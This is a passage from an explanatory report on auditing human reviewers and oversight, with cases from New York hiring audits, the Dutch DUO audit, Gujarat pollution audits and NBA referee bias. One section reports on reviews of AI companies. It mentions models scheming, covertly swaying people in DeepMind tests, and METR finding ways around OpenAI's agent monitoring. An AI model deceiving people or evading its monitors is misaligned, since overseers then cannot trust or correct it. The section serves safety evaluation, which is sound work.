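The agency said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had kept it from doing more. It accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better reviews of published audits. But it declined to look for violations beyond those reported in complaints, to study why complaints were so rare, or to commit to investigating all the potential violations the comptroller had found.

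### The Dutch audit that reached the staff

Algorithm Audit's 2024 study of the Dutch student finance agency DUO analyzed the risk profile separately from the staff's manual selection, and so found that the manual step had roughly tripled the disparity. An audit that followed New York's approach would have examined only the risk score and missed most of the disparity.

The separation was limited because the figures didn't identify individual officials. DUO could use the result to decide which stage to repair, but not whether anyone had acted improperly.

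DUO had asked for this audit itself, so the arrangement had the same weakness as Gujarat's old rules, yet the findings were still damaging to DUO. One reason may be that the key figures came from Statistics Netherlands, which neither DUO nor the auditor controlled. PwC, a much larger firm, had only postcode statistics and reached a much vaguer conclusion. This suggests that good data can matter as much as who appoints the auditor, though a single frank report doesn't show that hired auditors are usually frank.

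### Outside reviews of AI companies

The companies that build the most capable AI models face few detailed rules on audits, so outside reviewers depend heavily on what a company chooses to show them. Some reviewers have only the company's published documents.

Barrett and colleagues (2026) reviewed a Google DeepMind safety case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this one, the company argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend.

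Part of the argument depended on human oversight. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary supervision stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company. To sabotage a company under similar supervision, an AI system would therefore need to be as good at hiding its actions as the stealthiest people. DeepMind's tests suggested that the model lacked that level of skill.

The reviewers concluded that the company had claimed this oversight was strong without demonstrating it. In its safety case, the company promised "threat modelling and examples" but supplied neither. It also didn't specify who would review the model's work, what they could approve, how quickly they could step in or how they would shut the model down.

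Barrett and colleagues also looked for cases where ordinary oversight had failed. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Neither failure required concealment, so an AI system might not need great stealth to do similar damage.

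Supervising an AI system may also be harder than supervising an employee, because the system works faster and can produce more than people have time to read. In one of DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions undetected 35–56% of the time.

None of this shows that DeepMind's oversight is weak in practice. The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the project for three months, and their only contact with the company was a clarification at the start and a chance for it to comment on a draft. They didn't test any human reviewers. They judged the document by the standard needed for a decision to deploy a model, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it for that or had written it as research. They also set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the authors' natural tendency to look for evidence that supports their own case.

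For future reviews, they recommend that companies let trusted outsiders run tests, read logs and watch how the controls behave. A company that can't allow this should at least provide sample logs, examples of failures and near misses, and evidence that people actually applied the controls. If it has to keep some evidence secret, it should say that the evidence exists and explain what part it plays in the argument.

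An auditor can get more access without the public learning more. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, used Anthropic's internal data to estimate how fast the company's models were improving. It found that they were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and thought that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the increase. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers.

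That reason is plausible, but it comes from a company with an interest in what the public reads. METR had seen the evidence and could tell readers that much of it was missing, but readers still have to trust METR's judgment on the part they would most like to check. A second group with access to the full version could check whether the redactions hid anything that would change the conclusion. The assessment also concerned the speed of research, so it provides little evidence about whether Anthropic's human reviewers can catch a faulty output.

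METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) came closer to testing oversight itself. Researchers with deep access looked for ways around the system OpenAI used to watch its AI agents, and they found several.

### Whether a weak audit is worse than none

Critics of mandatory audits worry about false assurance. Gerchick and colleagues cite the term "audit washing" for audits that make an organisation look accountable when it isn't. New York's law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and go on using the tool, though it may still face a claim under discrimination law. Yet when the law took effect, one news outlet reported that companies would have to prove their software "isn't sexist or racist".

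This is Green's worry about human oversight, one level up: an auditor who can't catch bad reviewers can make them seem reliable.

If we assume that auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation, the Gujarat figures give a rough idea of how little use a weak audit can be.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that any reading was over the limit | 44% | 38% |
| Chance that a reading was over the limit when the auditor reported it as within the limit | 34% | 8% |

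Under the old rules, readers could learn almost nothing from a favourable report. A neighbour who took one as proof that the water was clean would have been wrong about a third of the time, and might have stopped asking questions. The regulator already knew this and reviewed the reports mostly as a formality.

An auditor that depends on the client has little reason to invent a problem, so any fault it reports deserves to be taken seriously. DUO's audit is an example. Someone judging a bank's oversight can therefore give a hired auditor's criticism more weight than its praise.

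Supporters of mandatory audits can also point out that voluntary ones come mainly from organisations that expect to do well. Even a poor mandate produces audits that can be studied and improved. Duflo and colleagues could assign auditors by lottery because the law already required plants to be audited. Gerchick and colleagues, and later the comptroller, could find faults in New York's audits because the city required employers to publish them.

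Back-checkers need checking too. Lam and colleagues cite the term "regress of mistrust" for this problem, in which each new layer of auditing moves the public's trust onto another group that needs auditing. A second layer still helps, because anyone who wants a false report then has to corrupt two groups that don't know in advance which work both will check.

The criticism that audits give false assurance therefore applies strongly to a law that lets employers choose their auditors, leaves out the people who make decisions and sets no consequence for a bad result, but much less to mandatory audits in general. Gujarat's old and new rules both required an audit, and only the old rules produced unreliable reports.

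### A checklist for appointing an auditor

| | What to arrange | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | A regulator, the board or a lottery chooses from qualified auditors, who sell the organisation nothing else. The organisation announces the audit before it starts. | The manager of the reviewers picks the auditor, or an earlier audit ended without a report. |
| Pay | The fee comes from a common fund if possible. It is fixed in advance, covers the full cost of the work and doesn't depend on the result. | The price is too low to pay for the tests described. |
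| Access | The auditor chooses the files, places seeded cases, speaks to reviewers without their managers and sees instructions from outside the written policy. | The organisation selects the sample, or lets the auditor test the AI system but not the people. |
| Publication | Before work starts, both sides agree to publish the scope, methods, results and any refusals of access. The report marks each redaction and gives the reason, and old reports stay online. | The organisation can veto the report, or publishes a pass without saying what the auditor tested. |
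| Back-checks | A separate team repeats a random share of the work without warning, perhaps a fifth. Its findings affect the auditor's pay or future appointments. | Nobody outside the audit firm can repeat any of the work. |

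## Acting on an audit finding

A bank can pay for an honest audit and still waste it. The head of lending may dispute the method until everyone loses interest, or dismiss one loan officer and do nothing for the applicants that officer wrongly refused. The board can make both outcomes less likely by agreeing before the audit starts on what will follow a bad result and who will decide.

### From a flag to a correction

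Suppose an auditor flags a loan officer for treating group B worse than group A, and nobody knows yet whether the officer's manager encouraged it. It is safest to assume the manager might have, so the manager should provide information but not make any decisions about the finding.

| Step | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Protect the records | Copy the decisions, screens, assignment logs and managers' messages before anyone involved hears of the flag | The auditor, with authority the board gave in advance |
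| 2. Check the data | Look for duplicate files, wrong group labels and changes of policy | The auditor, with a second analyst repeating the work |
| 3. Decide a sample again | A blind panel judges the files afresh | The auditor draws the sample, and the board picks the panel from another office |
| 4. Hear the reviewer | The officer sees the files and the method, and can explain or challenge them | Someone outside the lending department |
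| 5. Estimate the past harm | Work out how many earlier decisions were probably wrong | The auditor |
| 6. Correct the decisions | Reopen cases, tell the people affected and compensate them where a new decision comes too late | The board |
| 7. Change the role | Fix the cause, whether that is the officer, the workload, the policy or the manager | The board |
| 8. Test again | Repeat the original test on new cases, more than once | An auditor the board appoints |

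If board members may be involved too, the decisions should go to a regulator or another outside body. The advisory board in Ditz and colleagues' threat model only issues guidelines, so an organisation that wanted such a board to handle accusations would have to give it that power beforehand.

The panel shouldn't see the officer's decision, the AI's recommendation, or the applicant's name and group. It should also receive files from other officers, so that it doesn't know whose work is in question. The officer's hearing comes after the panel's review because an officer can answer questions about 12 specific files much better than a complaint about a percentage. It comes before the estimate of past harm because the officer's answers may change which files the estimate should cover. If the officer says "my manager told me to refuse these", the auditor has to look at the manager's other staff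 as well.

In the earlier example, the officer refused 510 applicants from group B. Suppose the panel reviews a random 100 of them and would have approved 12. By the Wilson method, the true share is probably between 7% and 20%, or about 35 to 100 wrongly refused people. The sample identifies only 12 of them, so the bank has to review the other 410 files to find the rest. At half an hour each, that would take one person about five weeks. The bank could sensibly start with the 50 applicants whom the model had recommended and the officer refused.

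The panel would probably reverse some of group A's refusals too. The difference between the groups matters for judging the officer, but every wrongly refused applicant deserves a new decision, whoever was at fault.

Ratings used to train a chatbot are harder to correct, because deleting a prejudiced contractor's ratings doesn't change a model that has already learnt from them. The developer has to retrain the reward model without those ratings and check whether its scores change enough to justify retraining the chatbot.

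### Basketball referees after the headlines

The clearest case of an audit that may have changed human judges comes from American basketball. In *Racial Discrimination Among NBA Referees*, Price and Wolfers (2010) examined whether the difference in fouls called against Black and white players in the National Basketball Association (NBA) changed with the racial mix of each game's three-referee crew. A player's rough style or a referee's strictness can't produce such a change on its own, as long as the league doesn't match crews to teams by race.

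In the 1991 to 2002 seasons, NBA players received 0.182 more fouls per 48 minutes from refereeing crews entirely of the other race than from crews entirely of their own. That is about 4% more, or one extra foul every five and a half full games. Price and Wolfers calculated that the difference was enough to affect the outcome of an appreciable number of games. They couldn't tell whether white or Black referees were responsible for it.

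The New York Times put the study on its front page in May 2007, and the league rejected it. The league's consultants, the Segal Company, objected that Price and Wolfers knew only which crew had worked each game, not which referee had called each foul. The consultants had data on about 148,000 individual calls from November 2004 to January 2007. Their main model explained 14% of the variation in calls with or without race as a variable. They found no material difference in the accuracy of calls between racial pairings.

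Knowing who made each call is an advantage, but the 14% figure is a poor test of bias. Segal itself noted that foul rates had a standard deviation of 3.34. Even if half the players faced a crew of their own race and half did not, a gap of 0.18 fouls would explain less than 0.1% of that variation, and the figure would still round to 14%. An auditor should ask how large the gap is and how precisely the data measure it, because a bias can change results while explaining almost none of the variation between cases.

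Wolfers (2007), in *Understanding the NBA Analysis*, replied that two of the consultants' three relevant models showed statistically significant bias, and that the third ignored differences in playing style. The league had not let him examine its data, although he had offered to sign a confidentiality agreement and work on anonymised records in its offices. Three outside experts who reviewed both analyses for the Times found the academics' case stronger, according to CBS News' *Study On Race Calls Foul On NBA Referees*. One of the experts, the economist David Berri, later wrote in Time that Price and Wolfers eventually got access to the data and found that it supported their case.

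Later research suggests why the two sides could disagree about the same sport. Mocan and Osborne-Christenson (2024), in *In-Group Favoritism and Peer Effects in Wrongful Acquittals*, found no racial bias in the fouls referees called, whether the calls were right or wrong. But a player was 27% more likely to get away with a foul if the referee was of the same race. An audit of only the calls referees made would miss this, just as an audit of only a moderator's account closures would miss the favoured users whose accounts stayed open.

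### Why the bias disappeared

Pope, Price and Wolfers (2014), in *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias*, repeated the original test on later seasons:

| Seasons | Extra fouls per 48 minutes from a crew of the other race |
|---|---|
| 1991–2002 (original study) | 0.182 |
| 2003–2006 (before the publicity) | 0.230 |
| 2007–2010 (after the publicity) | −0.0002 |

The middle row makes it unlikely that the original finding was a fluke or that the bias was already fading. The estimated fall after 2006 has a standard error of 0.130, so its 95% interval runs from a fall of about 0.49 to a rise of about 0.03, which includes no change. However, a separate test on yearly estimates found a significant shift in 2007.

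The researchers looked for signs that the league had acted. Of 66 regular referees, 55 stayed on, and those who left had been no more biased than the rest. New referees were no less biased than their colleagues, and the share of mixed-race crews hardly changed. League officials said they had not discussed the study with referees or changed their training or incentives. Pope and colleagues concluded that the referees had probably corrected themselves once they knew about the bias. The 2018 published version of *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* is more cautious, and also lists pressure from the league and changes in how players behaved as possible explanations.

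A betting scandal is another possible explanation. In August 2007, the league ordered an investigation after the referee Tim Donaghy was accused of betting on games he officiated, according to the Associated Press' *Report finds Donaghy the only rogue referee* (2008). The league then hired a retired general to run referee operations and an executive to search betting patterns for signs of biased refereeing, The Washington Times (2008) reported. The first season after the publicity was therefore also the first after the scandal, so referees had two reasons to expect that someone was studying their calls.

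The women's league, the WNBA, offers a partial comparison because it had separate referees. *Racial bias, colorism, and overcorrection* (Colombe, Krumer and colleagues, 2025) found no bias there before 2007. From 2007 to 2010, players received 0.26 fewer fouls per 40 minutes from a crew of the other race, and the difference faded after 2010. It looks as if fair referees heard about a problem elsewhere and overcorrected. The same pattern appeared when the researchers measured the difference between referees' and players' skin tone on a continuous scale. When they instead sorted everyone into Black and non-Black, the effect was statistically significant with labels that people assigned from photographs. With labels from software, which counted 23 Black referees instead of 27, the effect was smaller and could have been chance.

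Pipke (2025), in *Revisiting Racial Bias in NBA Refereeing*, assembled a new dataset and found that racial bias in the men's league came back from 2015 to 2019 and vanished again from 2020. The bias was also lower where and when Black Lives Matter protests were more intense. That fits the idea that awareness reduces bias, though the protests might coincide with other changes.

There is good evidence that NBA referees were biased and that the bias then fell to about zero for some years. The evidence that the audit caused the fall is suggestive, since there was no group of NBA referees who hadn't heard the news. A bank could learn more by telling a randomly chosen half of its offices about a finding three months before the rest. It should do this only if something else, such as a second approver, protects applicants in the meantime.

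### Remedies and their evidence

Feedback about a person's own bias has the best experimental support. *Revealing Stereotypes*, by Alesina, Carlana and colleagues, found that teachers in Italy gave immigrant students lower grades than equally able natives. The study covered 533 teachers in 65 schools (J-PAL, *Revealing Stereotypes about Immigrant Students to Middle School Teachers in Italy*). Teachers took an implicit association test, and those who learnt their scores before grading had a smaller gap between the grades they gave immigrants and natives.

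A second experiment compared showing teachers their own scores with giving them general advice on avoiding bias, the usual content of bias training. The average effects were similar, but teachers with the strongest negative stereotypes responded only to their own scores. General training may therefore have no effect on the people who most need it.

Personal feedback can also make fair people overcorrect. In the 2018 working paper, Alesina and colleagues warned that it may affect teachers who weren't acting in a biased way. An auditor who reports a gap to a reviewer should give its direction, size and uncertainty, because a reviewer who is told only "you may be biased" has to guess how much to compensate.

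Feedback on outcomes works only for errors that people see. Mocan and Osborne-Christenson found that referees adjusted from month to month after wrongly calling fouls, but not after missing them, although both kinds of error affected who refereed the playoffs. Since a loan officer sees defaults but not the refused applicants who would have repaid, outcome feedback could lead the officer to refuse more people.

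Hiding irrelevant attributes makes good sense because nobody can react to a name they don't see. But the attribute has to be hidden from the person as well as the model. In the Joint Research Centre experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues hid nationality from the fair AI but not from the professionals, and the professionals' nationality bias didn't shrink. Other details, such as a school or a district, can also reveal the attribute.

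There is little direct evidence for the remaining remedies, including written reasons. Rotation breaks up relationships that could turn corrupt, but Gujarat's three-year limit on auditing the same plant didn't stop false reports. The NBA's investigator recommended a protected reporting channel, in the form of an anonymous hotline, after the betting scandal, but the league made so many changes at once that nobody can isolate the hotline's effect. A hotline is also useless if the reports go to the person they concern. OpenAI's employees warned people who had the power to act but also had a release date to meet.

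### What a second approver adds

Requiring two people to approve a case seems to make errors very rare. If each reviewer wrongly approves a share p of bad cases, and their errors have a correlation of r, then

share that both wrongly approve = p² + r × p(1 − p)

If two reviewers each approve 10% of bad cases and their errors are independent, both approve 1% of bad cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, that share rises to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%.

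| Correlation between errors | Bad cases approved, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| One reviewer only | 100 |
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 55 |
| 1 | 100 |

If the two reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer stops only 45 of the 100 bad cases that the first one lets through, instead of the 90 expected if their errors were independent. The bank still pays for two full reviews and refuses more good applicants than it would with one reviewer. If each reviewer wrongly refuses 5% of good cases, the pair refuses about 7.4%.

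A shared AI assistant could easily produce a correlation of that size. Suppose its summary hides the fault in 5% of bad cases, and both reviewers approve them. Each reviewer also independently misses about 5% of the other bad cases. Each still wrongly approves about 10% of bad cases, but together they approve about 5.3%. The second approver should therefore work from the original file, without seeing the assistant's summary or the first reviewer's decision. Having reviewers judge the case before they see the AI's answer is a weaker protection, because people often abandon a right answer once they see the AI's.

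Reviewers who share an employer may fear the same manager, and those who share training may have learnt the same mistake. A second approver from another department, with a different boss, helps with both problems. Mixing backgrounds can help too, but the basketball evidence shows that not every mix does. Mocan and Osborne-Christenson found that Black referees favoured Black players unless both colleagues were white, and that white referees favoured white players only when both colleagues were Black. If that pattern holds, a crew of two Black referees and one white referee would show both kinds of favouritism, and a crew of one Black referee and two white referees would show neither.

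An organisation can measure how much two reviewers' errors overlap by having them separately review the same cases, seeded with known faults. Suppose each reviewer misses about 10% of the faults overall. If the second also misses about 10% of the faults the first missed, their errors are close to independent. If the second misses 55% of them, the correlation between their errors is about 0.5.

### How sure to be before acting

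A reviewer who is falsely accused can lose their job and reputation. The accusation can also make colleagues afraid to override the AI at all, or lead them to favour one group to improve their statistics. If an audit misses bias or bribery, the reviewer can go on harming people whose files they handle.

Let F be the harm of acting against an innocent reviewer and M the harm of failing to act against a guilty one. Acting does less expected harm than waiting when the probability of guilt is above

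F / (F + M)

A larger F raises the threshold and a larger M lowers it. The right threshold also depends on the action, as these invented values show:

| Action | F | M | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a second approver to the officer's cases | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Dismiss the officer, with no other protection for applicants | 50 | 20 | 71% |
| Dismiss the officer, with a second approver already in place | 50 | 5 | 91% |

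In the company with 200 reviewers, about 46% of those flagged once were actually biased. That is easily high enough to justify requiring a second approver, but far too low to justify dismissal. Of those flagged again on new cases, about 93% were biased, which is just above the highest threshold here. The company must still rule out causes other than chance.

The last two rows show why an easy precaution should come first. Once a second approver protects applicants, waiting does less harm, so the bank can require stronger proof before it ends someone's career.

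When one bad approval could be catastrophic, as when an engineer supervises a powerful AI agent, M may be so large that even slight suspicion justifies removing the engineer's power to approve. The employer can keep F small by continuing to pay the engineer, telling as few people as possible, and setting a date by which it will either present evidence or restore the engineer's role.
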